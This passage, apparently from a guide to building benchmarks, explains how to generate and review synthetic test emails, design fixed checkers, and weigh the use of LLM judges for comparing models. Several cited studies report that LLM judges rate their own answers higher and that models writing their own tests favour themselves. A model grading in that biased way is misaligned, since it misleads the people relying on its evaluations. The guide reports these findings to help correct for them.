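Forty seeds are enough to rule out a bad candidate, but the manufacturer needs more cases to compare two good models. It could keep taking real emails from its archive, which are the best evidence of what suppliers write, but writing the answers is slow because two people have to work out each record independently. A generated case comes with its record, so only one person has to check it, which saves a modest amount of staff time. Generation can also supply kinds of email that arrive only once or twice a year, and lets the team change one detail at a time to see whether it matters. For ordinary order confirmations, though, a company with time to spare would do better to write records for more real emails.

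### Three ways to vary a seed

The team can fill a template with new values, have a program alter the email in a known way, or have a language model write new text. Here is what each method might do with the email about the bolts, which arrived on 2 March:

| Version | Email | Correct record |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | "Order 4471: we can send 120 bolts (FB-08) at €0.42 each. They will arrive on 14 March instead of 7 March." | 4471, FB-08, 120, €0.42, 14 March |
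| Template | "Order 5180: we can send 75 bolts (FB-12) at €0.61 each. They will arrive on 27 March instead of 20 March." | 5180, FB-12, 75, €0.61, 27 March |
| Program adds a sentence | The seed, plus "Our office will be closed on 21 March." | Same as the seed |
| Program deletes the price | The seed without "at €0.42 each" | Same as the seed, but with no price |
| Language model | "Hi Anna, bad news about the FB-08s, they won't be with you on the 7th after all. You'll have all 120 on the 14th. Still 42 cents apiece. This is for 4471." | Same as the seed |

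With a template, a program puts the same values into the email and the record, so the two almost always match. The values still have to make sense. Goods can't arrive before the supplier writes the email, and the program shouldn't write a date as "03/04", which could mean 3 April or 4 March.

A hundred emails made from one template test little except whether the values filled in matter, which they sometimes do. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made templates from 48 prompts that set a length for the answer, then filled in 76 lengths from 50 to 800 words. The results of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, depended heavily on the length requested. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many of the prompts.

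Programmed alterations help identify what confuses a model. If a model reliably passes the seed but often fails once the email mentions the office closure, the extra date is probably the cause. A program can also add a signature with a phone number, quote an earlier message below the reply, or insert typing errors. It must leave the five values alone, because a typing error in "FB-08" would change the correct answer.

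A language model produces the most varied text. In the last row of the table, for example, the email doesn't name the month, so the reader has to know when it arrived. Templates don't reproduce this habit of real suppliers. But a language model can also leave out the quantity or add a second delivery date, so its emails need the most careful review. A reasonable mix for each seed is one template version, one programmed alteration and two emails written by language models.

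### Starting from the correct record

When a language model writes the email, the team should choose the record first and then ask the model for an email that expresses it. If a model instead worked out the correct record from a finished email, it would be doing the job the benchmark is supposed to test, and its misreadings would end up in the records, just as they would if the team copied records from the company's order system. These mistakes are most likely on difficult emails, which are also the ones that best distinguish two good models.

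Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, had GPT-4o mini write questions together with their answers. Questions from a simple prompt scored 0.69 for the correctness of their answers, on a scale where human-written maths questions score 1. The researchers then built BenchMaker, which checks each part of a question as it writes, then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the stored one, it compares the reasoning behind the two and picks one. BenchMaker's questions scored 0.92. Answering repeatedly would help less with a mistake that the model makes every time, because the stored answer and the most common answer would then agree.

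A model that writes both the question and the answer may also avoid anything it finds difficult. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three models for texts in Bemba and Aymara, sometimes alone and sometimes with an English translation. The models were better at translating the texts they had written with a translation. The difference was large for Gemini 2.5 Pro and tiny for Claude Opus 4. If the manufacturer chooses the record, the model can still avoid awkward phrasing but not awkward values.

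But an email generated from the record may state the answer too plainly. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a test of library classification in which each newer document was generated from a specification of its subject, genre, audience and so on. Of the generated documents, 19.1% named their own subject class within the first 200 words, compared with 6.1% of passages from real books. Deleting the words that gave away the labels lowered scores by 3.4 points on the generated documents and 1.2 points on the books.

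A model given the manufacturer's record may likewise write "Delivery date: 14 March 2026", though few suppliers state the date that way. The team can tell the model to be less direct, but it may overcorrect. When Bommarito told models not to use the topic words as labels, the share of one model's documents that leaked them fell from 82.2% to 4.4%, but the share of assigned topics that the documents covered also fell, by 11.7 percentage points across two models. A model told to be indirect about a delivery date might write an email that doesn't let anyone work out the date.

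Other generators start from real documents. YourBench, for example, writes test questions about documents the user supplies. This makes a test easy to refresh, but Bommarito notes that what the labels mean then depends on the model that generated them. If the manufacturer used its old emails this way, the emails would be real, but a model would still have produced the records from them.

### How many generated cases are faulty

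Yuan and colleagues checked 80 of BenchMaker's questions by hand. Three had wrong answers and three were confusing, so 7.5% were faulty. With a sample of 80, the true rate could be from about 3% to 16%. They also had a language model look for faults, and it flagged five questions, only three of which were among the six that people had found. Relying on the model would have left three faulty questions in and removed two good ones.

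At a rate of 7.5%, 12 of the manufacturer's 160 generated cases would be faulty. This does little harm if the faults affect both models equally. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), includes a formula for this case. If a share K of the cases is faulty and both models have the same pass rate on those cases, then

observed gap = (1 − K) × gap on the sound cases

Twelve faulty cases are 6% of the full 200, so a gap of 2 points would shrink to 1.88. But faults can also favour one model. Suppose the expected answers for four cases contain a wrong delivery date that matches the current model's usual misreading. The current model passes all 20 runs on these cases, and a candidate that reads the dates correctly fails all 20, which alone puts it 2 points behind.

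Generated cases still need checking after a good first batch. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests: CondaQA, which tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. The researchers kept rewriting their prompts and checking 16 questions by hand. In the end they had the model write eight questions per passage and keep the first one that passed a series of filters.

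The final DROP prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16, but in a larger sample only 88.7% were valid, and for CondaQA only 72.8% were. When 88.7% of questions are valid, a sample of 16 still has a 15% chance of containing no invalid ones, and a team that tries many prompts will eventually get such a sample by luck. The manufacturer should therefore review all 160 cases.

### Reviewing the cases

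The review can follow these steps:

1. Someone who knows the orders reads the email and the prompt without seeing the stored record, and fills in the five fields.
2. A program compares this answer with the stored record. If they differ, a second person decides whether the reviewer slipped or the case is faulty.
3. The reviewer accepts or rejects the case and gives a reason from a fixed list.
4. A program looks for near-copies among the accepted cases, and the team keeps one of each group.
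5. The team logs how many cases it rejected, by reason and by the method or model that produced them.

The list of reasons might be:

| Reason for rejection | Example |
|---|---|
| The email doesn't support the record | The model left out the quantity |
| More than one record fits | The email gives the date as "03/04" |
| The facts are impossible | The goods arrive before the supplier writes |
| No supplier would write it | The email lists all five values under the names of the fields |
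| It is a near-copy | Only the greeting differs from another email |

Reviewers should not reject a case because a model fails it, since that would make the benchmark easier, especially for that model. If several models' answers differ from the stored record, it makes sense for a second person to reread the email, but people should still decide whether to keep the case.

A reviewer who fills in the fields blind will catch most wrong records, but is more likely to miss ambiguous emails, because they may choose the intended reading without noticing the other one. The team can test for this by hiding ten deliberately faulty cases, some of them ambiguous, among the rest. If the reviewer misses three, some real faults have probably got through too.

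Dong and colleagues tested their automatic reviewer this way. They gave GPT-5-mini the code that marks the answers and asked it to find flawed prompts. It caught 898 of 900 planted flaws, and then 2,997 of 3,000. Yuan and colleagues' model found only three of six. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, and access to the marking code may also have helped.

To find near-copies, Xu and colleagues compared the strings of characters in each text with those in every other text by the same model. They averaged each text's five highest similarity scores, and a high average meant that the model was repeating itself. The manufacturer can do the same with the emails that language models wrote, after blanking out the five values. Otherwise, emails that differ only in those values will get lower similarity scores. Template versions are near-copies by design, so the team should limit how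 many it makes.

Suppose the team generates 200 cases and rejects 40. Which cases it rejected matters more than the overall rate of 20%. If the team rejects 35% of one model's emails and 10% of another's, the first model's accepted emails probably contain more undetected faults too. If the team rejects mostly long threads, the benchmark will have too few of them, and the team should generate more long threads to replace them.

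Bommarito's experience shows why the reasons matter. One model returned no document at all in 14.6% of calls, mostly when asked for a short text. Without a record of these failures, the collection would have had too few short documents from that model, and nobody would have known why. An automatic check for documents that stated their own labels flagged 15% to 20% of the documents, but most of those were fine. After Bommarito narrowed the rule, it flagged only 2.48% of the same collection. A few rejected cases are worth rereading, as well as accepted ones.

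### Cases that are correct but too easy

A case can pass this review and still be a poor test. Gill and colleagues asked researchers to compare passages edited by GPT-4 Turbo with passages edited by people. The researchers generally thought GPT-4 Turbo's versions followed the guidelines better, but models scored higher on those versions, and the ranking of the models differed between the two sets.

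Something similar happens with search queries. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 real queries with 31 written by language models. The real queries were shorter, and search systems tended to score higher on the generated ones.

Generated tests can still rank models well. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had 13 models each write multiple-choice questions about passages from 12 existing datasets. They then calculated the rank correlation between models' scores on each generated test and their scores on the human-written questions.

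| Author of the questions | Rank correlation with human-written questions |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 |
| A mix of five models | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 |

The smallest model failed badly, but larger models didn't always do better, since Llama 3.1 8B outperformed GPT-4.1. The questions from GPT-4.1 mini were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. They were also very long, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail helped models find the answer. With open-ended questions, the mix of five models had a correlation of only 0.61.

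BenchMaker's language questions did even better by a slightly different measure. The scores of 21 models on them correlated at 0.97 with the same models' scores on MMLU-Pro, an established public benchmark. But the models in these studies differed widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank correctly. The results are therefore only weak evidence that generated questions can separate two good models that are 2 points apart. Majurski and Matuszek say their method isn't yet suitable for testing the most capable models.

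The scores are less reliable than the rankings. Bommarito ranked 24 models that turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. The ranking on generated documents was similar to the rankings on real book passages (a correlation of 0.87) and library records (0.77). But a simple classifier scored 0.88 out of 1 when trained and tested on the generated documents, 0.51 when trained and tested on the book passages, and 0.56 when trained and tested on the library records. A 96% pass rate on the manufacturer's generated emails therefore isn't a reliable forecast of the pass rate on real ones.

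It can check how realistic the generated emails are by comparing them with the 200 real emails it has already sorted. For each kind of email, it can compare the typical length and the shares that have spelling mistakes, include quoted messages, or name the fields outright. It can also show a colleague sets of four real emails and one generated one, a test used on the arithmetic problems in GSM1k. If the colleague picks out the generated email much more than a fifth of the time, the generated emails differ noticeably from the real ones.

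To check difficulty, the team can run a model that isn't part of the comparison on both the seeds and the cases generated from them. If the model passes 88% of its runs on the seeds and 98% on the generated cases, the generated cases are too easy, and the team can ask for longer threads, more quoted messages or less direct wording. As with the seeds, the team should not use the current model's failures to select emails.

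### Whether a test favours the model that wrote it

Xu and colleagues also studied whether a model does better on a test of its own making. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated every text into English. The researchers ranked the translations and calculated

self-bias = rank on the model's own test − average rank on the other models' tests

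Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means that a model does better on its own test. In one version of the experiment, an independent program graded the translations. In the other, the model that wrote the test also graded it. On average, each model moved up by this many places on its own test:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
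| Wrote and graded the test | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When the models did both jobs, each ranked itself first. This is another reason for the manufacturer to use a fixed checker instead of an LLM judge.

The models write poorly in these languages. They tended to reuse a few patterns of their own, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same phrases. When the models wrote the texts in English, the advantage from writing the test was close to zero. But on open-ended questions, GPT-4.1 still gained about 0.2 places in both English and Korean when it wrote and graded the test.

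Choosing varied texts helps a little. Using the most varied quarter of the texts instead of a random quarter reduced the advantage from 0.21 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1.

Other evidence from English is mixed. Rahmani and colleagues found that search systems based on GPT models did better on queries written by GPT-4, but the study had only 18 such queries, and the systems' ranking changed less than their scores. Bommarito had four models classify documents and found that they were not consistently more accurate on documents written by models from their own family. Their accuracy on those documents was between 5.3 points lower and 2.7 points higher than on other documents.

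If the manufacturer's suppliers write in English, any such advantage is probably small, but so is the gap between its two models, and the problem is easy to avoid. A company comparing a GPT model with a Claude model can have Gemini and an open model from another developer write the emails. Using two generators also limits the damage if one writes a poor test. In Majurski and Matuszek's multiple-choice experiment, the mix of five models did better than 12 of the 13 single models. If the company has to use a GPT or Claude model, it should use one of each and report the results separately for each model's emails.

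### What variants reveal that seeds do not

Variants of a seed can show whether a model can handle a kind of email or only one wording of it. Dong and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a public set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They added nine variants of each prompt: three reworded, three with an extra instruction that didn't conflict with the original, and three with a changed requirement or task. In one example, "at least 400 words" became "around 450 words", and the marking rule changed to match.

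GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions of a prompt only 78.4% of the time. Much of this drop comes from requiring ten passes instead of one, so it doesn't prove that the variants were harder than the originals. A model with a 95.9% chance of passing each version independently would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better because its failures were concentrated on certain prompts.

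The changes in ranking are more informative. Gemma 3 27B scored 84.3% on the original prompts, which placed it 17th among 26 open models, but it rose to 7th, with 61.6%, when a model had to pass all ten versions of a prompt. Another open model scored 87.6% on the original prompts but only 57.1% on all ten versions. A team choosing between these two models using only the original prompts would have picked the second, which was less dependable.

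GPT-5's results also depended on the type of variant. It passed an original and all three of its rewordings 90.4% of the time, but an original and all three versions with an extra instruction only 86.5% of the time.

The manufacturer can group each seed with its four generated cases in the same way. Suppose two models each fail 10 of the 200 emails. The first fails all five versions of two seeds, both about prices per hundred. The second fails one version of each of ten seeds, with no obvious pattern. Their pass rates are equal, but with the first model the manufacturer can send emails about prices per hundred to a person, while it can't predict which emails the second will misread.

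### Reporting seeds and generated cases separately

The company should also report the pass rates on seeds and generated cases separately. Suppose the results are:

| | Seeds | Generated cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 178 of 200 runs (89.0%) | 752 of 800 runs (94.0%) | 930 of 1,000 runs (93.0%) |
| Candidate | 178 of 200 runs (89.0%) | 772 of 800 runs (96.5%) | 950 of 1,000 runs (95.0%) |

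The candidate's whole lead comes from generated cases. The candidate may still be better, because a small gain could easily fail to show up in 40 seeds. But the generated emails may happen to suit it. There are also fewer independent cases than the 800 runs suggest, because five versions of one email tend to share the same difficulties.

The company should next check where the 20 extra passes came from. If they are spread over the templates, the programmed alterations and both language models' emails, the gain is more believable. If 16 of them come from emails by one language model, the candidate may just handle that model's style well. In either case, the company should write records for another 40 or so real emails and run the current model and the candidate on them before it switches.

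## Scoring answers without a language model as judge

All of these pass rates depend on the checker marking every record correctly. That is fairly easy in the manufacturer's case, because each of a record's five fields has one correct value. Other jobs allow many right answers, and the checker has to accept all of them and reject wrong ones.

### Six kinds of checker

The strictest kind of checker requires the answer to match the stored one exactly after normalisation, which removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and stray spaces. For example, "fb-08" matches "FB-08". The typical mistake is to remove too much. If the rule also drops zeros after a hyphen, "FB-8" will match "FB-08", though these could be two different bolts.

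Field-by-field comparison parses the answer as a record and applies a separate rule to each field. The order of the fields no longer matters, and the date rule can accept both "14 March 2026" and "2026-03-14" if the company's software does. A common bug is to check only the fields the model returned instead of the five it should have returned, which lets a record with only a correct order number pass.

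With a numeric tolerance, a number counts as right if it is close enough to the stored one. A supplier's price of €41.67 per hundred comes to €0.4167 each, and the checker might reasonably accept €0.417. The mistake is to set a tolerance that is too wide for the field. Quantities need none, and a tolerance of one cent on the price of a bolt allows an error of €500 on an order of 50,000.

For free text, the checker can look for required and forbidden content. For example, a reply to the supplier might have to contain "4471" and "14 March" but not "7 March". Simple text searches often match more than the author intended. "7 March" also occurs inside "17 March" and "27 March", and the reply "we cannot accept 14 March" contains the required date.

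When the answer is a program, the checker can run it on inputs with known outputs. The manufacturer might ask for a script that converts all prices to prices per piece and test it on 20 old price lists. Any script that produces the right outputs passes. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified demanded too much, but tests can also check too little. If all 20 lists quote prices per hundred, a script that divides every price by 100 will pass, even though it will get the prices wrong on lists that already quote them per piece.

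The loosest kind of check ignores what the model writes and looks only at the final state of a file or database. Suppose a model has to move order 4471 to 14 March in an order database, using as many commands as it likes. A typical mistake is to check only order 4471 afterwards, which would pass a model even if a careless command had moved every order to 14 March. The checker should compare the whole database with a copy from before the run and require that only that one date has changed. Each run also needs a fresh copy of the database so that changes from one run don't affect the next.

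The checker should be about as strict as whatever uses the answer. If the company's software rejects "14 March", the checker should too.

### Carlini's benchmark

Carlini (2024) used most of these methods in *My benchmark for large language models*, an early benchmark built around one person's work. He took nearly 100 tests from his past conversations with models. The tasks include rewriting a Python function in faster C, turning English sentences into database queries, and explaining a piece of compressed JavaScript.

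Carlini thought existing benchmarks resembled homework. His own benchmark mostly asked models to start a new program from a description, change existing code, or answer questions that are hard to phrase for a search engine. He typed each question as he normally would, without special prompting, and didn't care whether a model had reasoned its way to the answer or memorised it. He wanted to know how useful a model would be to him, and he acknowledged that these choices made the benchmark a poor test of general ability.

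To make tests easy to add, he wrote a small language for chaining steps together. This is a complete test:

`"Write hello world in python" >> LLMRun() >> PythonRun() >> SubstringEvaluator("hello world")`

The symbol >> means "and then do". According to Willison's *yet-another-applied-llm-benchmark*, the language is ordinary Python, in which Carlini gave the existing >> symbol a new meaning. The test sends the request to the model, runs the program it returns, and checks whether the output contains "hello world". Models often surround their code with explanation, so another step extracts the first block of code. The programs run in a Docker container, which isolates them from the rest of the computer.

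Most tests are scored by running the model's code, but some involve several exchanges. In one, the model must create a repository with git, which records the history of a project's files, and save a first version. The benchmark runs each command and returns the output to the model until a function detects that the task is complete or the model has used four commands. Another test connects the model directly to a database. GPT-4 worked out how the database was organised, looked up what it needed and made the right change, while most other models of the time made no progress.

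One test needs a second model. It asks for a C program that draws the American flag, and works like this:

1. The model under test writes the program.
2. The benchmark extracts the code, compiles it and runs it to produce an image.
3. A vision model, which can read images as well as text, answers the question "What flag is shown in this image?"
4. A fixed rule checks whether the reply contains "United States" or "USA".

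The vision model only has to name the flag and doesn't see the request, which leaves less room for bias than asking it to grade the program. The test is lenient, though. A flag with 40 stars would probably pass, and so would the vision model's reply "This is not the flag of the United States."

A less serious test also relies on a model for scoring. The model being tested writes ten film titles in emoji, then turns the emoji back into titles. It could pass with emoji that no person would understand.

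### Recasting an open-ended task

Some of Carlini's requests depended too much on their context for a program to mark the answers. In those cases he tried to write a new question that captured the essence of the task. The flag test began when he wanted a standard way to write an image file, which he would then build on for a contest for obscure C programs. It would be hard to check automatically whether code is a good starting point, but easy to check whether it produces a readable image.

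The manufacturer could treat its own open-ended tasks in the same way:

| Open-ended task | Checkable version | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a supplier who has changed the date | The reply gives the order number and the new date, and no other date | Whether it is polite, and whether it promises something the company can't do |
| Summarise a long thread | Return the final value of each of the five fields | Whether a buyer would find the summary clear |
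| Advise on a late order | Choose "wait", "chase" or "reorder" | Whether the reasons make sense |
| Explain a pricing script | Predict its output for three price lists | Whether the explanation would help a colleague |

Making a task checkable can also change it. Choosing among three actions is easier than thinking of one, and a model that correctly predicts a script's output may still explain the script badly. This matters most when two models do equally well on the checkable part. If both give the right date in 98% of replies, the better choice may depend entirely on the quality of the writing, which the check doesn't measure.

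### Blind grading by people

People can judge what the checker can't, but they should do so without knowing which model wrote which answer. For the supplier replies, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 50 emails at random and take one reply from each model.
2. Remove model names and give all replies the same layout.
3. Have a program put each pair in random order and keep the key in a separate file.
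4. Ask someone who deals with suppliers to read the email and both replies, then record which reply they prefer, or a tie, and whether each is good enough to send.
5. Have a second person grade at least 20 of the same pairs independently.
6. Open the key only when all the grades are in.

It is important to ask graders whether each reply is good enough to send, because a person can prefer one of two unusable replies. The team can also show each grader ten of the pairs again a few days later, with the two replies in the opposite order. If a grader changes their mind on four of the ten, their preferences are weak evidence.

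Even blind graders may favor longer responses. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that people chose the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons from one public set of votes. The longer responses may have been better, but comparing response lengths would show whether the preferred model also writes more. Human grading is also slow. At three minutes per pair, 50 pairs take two and a half hours, and all 1,000 pairs from the full benchmark would take more than a week of full-time work.

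### How checker errors distort a comparison

A checker can mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Let p be the true pass rate, m the share of right answers marked wrong, and w the share of wrong answers marked right. The observed pass rate is then

observed = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w

The first part is the right answers that pass, and the second is the wrong answers that slip through. Suppose the current model is truly right 80% of the time and the candidate 86%, and that w is 0.05 for both:

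| | True rate | m | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80% | 0.10 | 73.0% |
| Candidate, same format | 86% | 0.10 | 78.1% |
| Candidate, new format | 86% | 0.18 | 71.2% |

If the checker has the same error rates on both models, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 5.1, but the better model still leads. If the candidate's new format causes more checker errors, then with these numbers the candidate falls behind once its m exceeds about 0.16.

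Something similar happened on a large scale on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models. Its mathematics test had 1,324 hard problems and required answers to end with a set sentence. In one forum thread, *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed noticed that the model's score was suspiciously low, and a maintainer replied that correct answers in another format didn't count. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company then re-marked all 3,751 models with a better checker. The old one had failed at each stage of marking:

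| Stage | Answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "So it's 1/9" | The set sentence was missing, so the checker found nothing |
| Reading it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | The checker kept only the 0 |
| Comparing it | 0.333333, where the stored answer was 1/3 | The checker didn't allow for rounding |

Scores rose by an average of 4.66 points, and the top 20 changed completely. The rise was very uneven. Scores almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old checker couldn't read, and more than doubled for Qwen models.

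If the team knows m and w, it can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (observed − w) / (1 − m − w)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges and estimates the error rates from answers that people have also marked. But the error rates must be estimated separately for each model. If the manufacturer measures m on the current model and applies it to the candidate in its new format, the corrected rates are 80.0% and 77.9%, so the better model still looks worse, by slightly more than before the correction.

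Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a real judge's error rates can differ from one model to another. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions and measured 1 − m − w, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are no better than chance. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models in this test could make the better one look clearly worse. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's errors separately for each model. The same advice applies to a fixed checker.

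### Testing the checker

Before running either model, the team can test the checker on made-up answers. Besides the correct, empty and slightly wrong records it tries on each seed, the team should include the correct record in every format the company's software accepts, and some near misses, such as "1,200" for "120". Each answer needs a known verdict, and the team should rerun these tests whenever it changes the checker.

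Made-up answers only cover problems someone has thought of, so someone should also read the failures after the first full test. In the manufacturer's example, there are 70 from the current model and 50 from the candidate, which one person can read in an afternoon. It is best to mix them and hide which model wrote each one, because a reader who favors the candidate may otherwise excuse its odd formats but not the current model's. Reading only the candidate's failures is worse, because every correction then raises only the candidate's score.

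Reading failures reveals right answers that the checker marked wrong. To find wrong answers that it accepted, the team also has to read some of the answers that passed from each model. If 60 randomly chosen passes contain no mistakes, the share of bad records among that model's passes is probably below 5%. That is still a loose limit when two models are 2 points apart, so it helps to have a field-by-field checker simple enough to verify by reading its code.

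When the team finds a scoring error, it should correct the rule instead of changing individual marks, then use the new rule to rescore both models' saved answers. If the team kept the full replies, it doesn't need to run the models again. It should also count records with the right values in an unusable format separately from those with wrong values, since a prompt change can often fix the format.

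### The case against LLM judges

An LLM judge is also a checker, so it has values of m and w. Critics argue that these values depend on irrelevant factors, such as who wrote the answer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, but by very different amounts. The figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Removing the marking criteria made no real difference, and showing the models' names reduced the effect only slightly. The judges also ranked longer answers higher. Doctors had not finished grading the answers,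 so the study doesn't show which judges' rankings were right.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, checked judges' verdicts against the correct ones by using tasks that can be marked automatically. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing when GPT-5 had written it as when an unrelated model had. Yet GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on those tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can therefore be right nearly all the time and still be unfair in a comparison that includes its own answers. On medical conversations, which can't be marked objectively in this way, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points.

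Self-preference doesn't appear in every task. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which judges scored selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. The results may differ for generated text because it has a recognisable style that hiding the names doesn't remove.

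Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same items with two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" After subtracting the inconsistency that each judge showed when the instructions stayed the same, they found that rewording reduced agreement on average by 18 percentage points for 1-to-5 ratings of summaries, 6 points for yes-or-no questions about facts, and 3 to 5 points for choices between two texts. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a new prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a small change to the prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point, but overall agreement with people stayed about the same.

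Judges also change when developers update them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so more than half of the top 30% changed. It still wrote sensible, specific comments, so someone who read only those wouldn't have noticed the problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five updates it tested on essay marking changed how severe the judge was, and the direction wasn't consistent even within one company's models.

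These problems matter most when two models are close in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that language-model judges struggled to detect small but real differences between search systems. The judges were also more lenient than people and favoured systems based on language models.

### The case for LLM judges

A judge can quickly grade things that no fixed rule can, such as whether a reply is clear and polite. At 2 cents per reply, grading 2,000 replies would cost $40, while a person who needs two minutes for each would take about 67 hours. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots can produce far more text than people have time to grade. Without a judge, many teams could realistically read only a handful of replies.

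Judges can also agree well with people. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On a set of technical answers, the best judge's agreement with human labels was 0.62, while people's agreement with one another was 0.56. On a broader set of comparisons, the figures were 0.75 and 0.92. Balog and colleagues cite Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a model labelled results better than outside workers did and trained assessors regularly checked its labels.

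Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up their tests, argues that a team can trust a judge if it first compares the judge with an expert. Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends this process:

1. Find the one person whose opinion of the output matters most.
2. Have that person mark about 30 examples as pass or fail, explain each verdict in writing, and continue until no new kinds of failure turn up.
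3. Put some of those examples and explanations into the judge's prompt.
4. Compare the judge's verdicts with the expert's, improve the prompt and repeat.

At Honeycomb, a software company whose product turned plain English into database queries, the judge's verdicts matched the expert's more than 90% of the time after three rounds. The expert also found that he had judged some of the harder cases inconsistently.

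About half of Honeycomb's examples were failures, so simple agreement between the judge and the expert was a reasonable measure. Agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. If 930 of 1,000 replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 93% of the time but misses all 70 failures. Husain therefore recommends measuring separately how many failures the judge catches and how many of the replies it flags are actual failures. He also recommends repeating the comparison when the judge's model changes, and using ordinary code to check for errors that code can detect.

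Tang and colleagues suggest another way to test a judge. They give it two conversations, one of which has a single planted flaw, and ask it to choose the better one, locate the flaw and say what kind it is. The 21 judges they tested varied widely in performance, and several open models did better than leading commercial ones. The manufacturer could plant flaws, such as a promise to pay early, in good replies to suppliers and count how many a judge catches.

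### When each side is right

The critics are right about the manufacturer's order records. A fixed checker can compare five values at no cost, gives the same result every time and isn't biased toward any model, so a language model judge would only add errors.

Husain is right when the aim is instead to find where a product with open-ended output fails. In his illustrative table, an assistant fails on 18% of one kind of request and 75% of another. A judge that is wrong in a tenth of cases will still show that difference clearly.

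Using a judge to choose between two models is harder. If the manufacturer wants to compare thousands of supplier replies, it can reduce the known biases by using a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison, asking for pass or fail instead of a score, and keeping the judge's version and prompt fixed. A judge that compares replies side by side should see each pair in both orders, since Yang and colleagues found that even a strong judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Asking the same judge several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. With one small model, five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of different models reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

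When the judge's version has to change, Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on fixed examples. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples differently, the team has to regrade the old answers. If it is only uniformly stricter or more lenient, adjusting the scores is enough.

None of this makes a judge precise enough to confirm a gap of 2 points on its own. Suppose 93% of both models' replies are good, and the judge wrongly rejects 3% of one model's good replies and 5% of the other's. It would then score two equally good models almost 2 points apart. To measure the difference in the judge's error rates to within 2 points, people would have to label more than 700 good replies from each model, which would mean grading most of the 1,000 replies per model themselves.

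## Running every case several times

A model may produce different records from the same email, even though a fixed checker always gives the same record the same mark. It might read the email about the bolts correctly four times and enter the wrong date, 7 March, the fifth time. If two models each have an 80% chance of reading that email correctly and each is run once, one will pass and the other will fail about a third of the time.

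### Why the same email gets different answers

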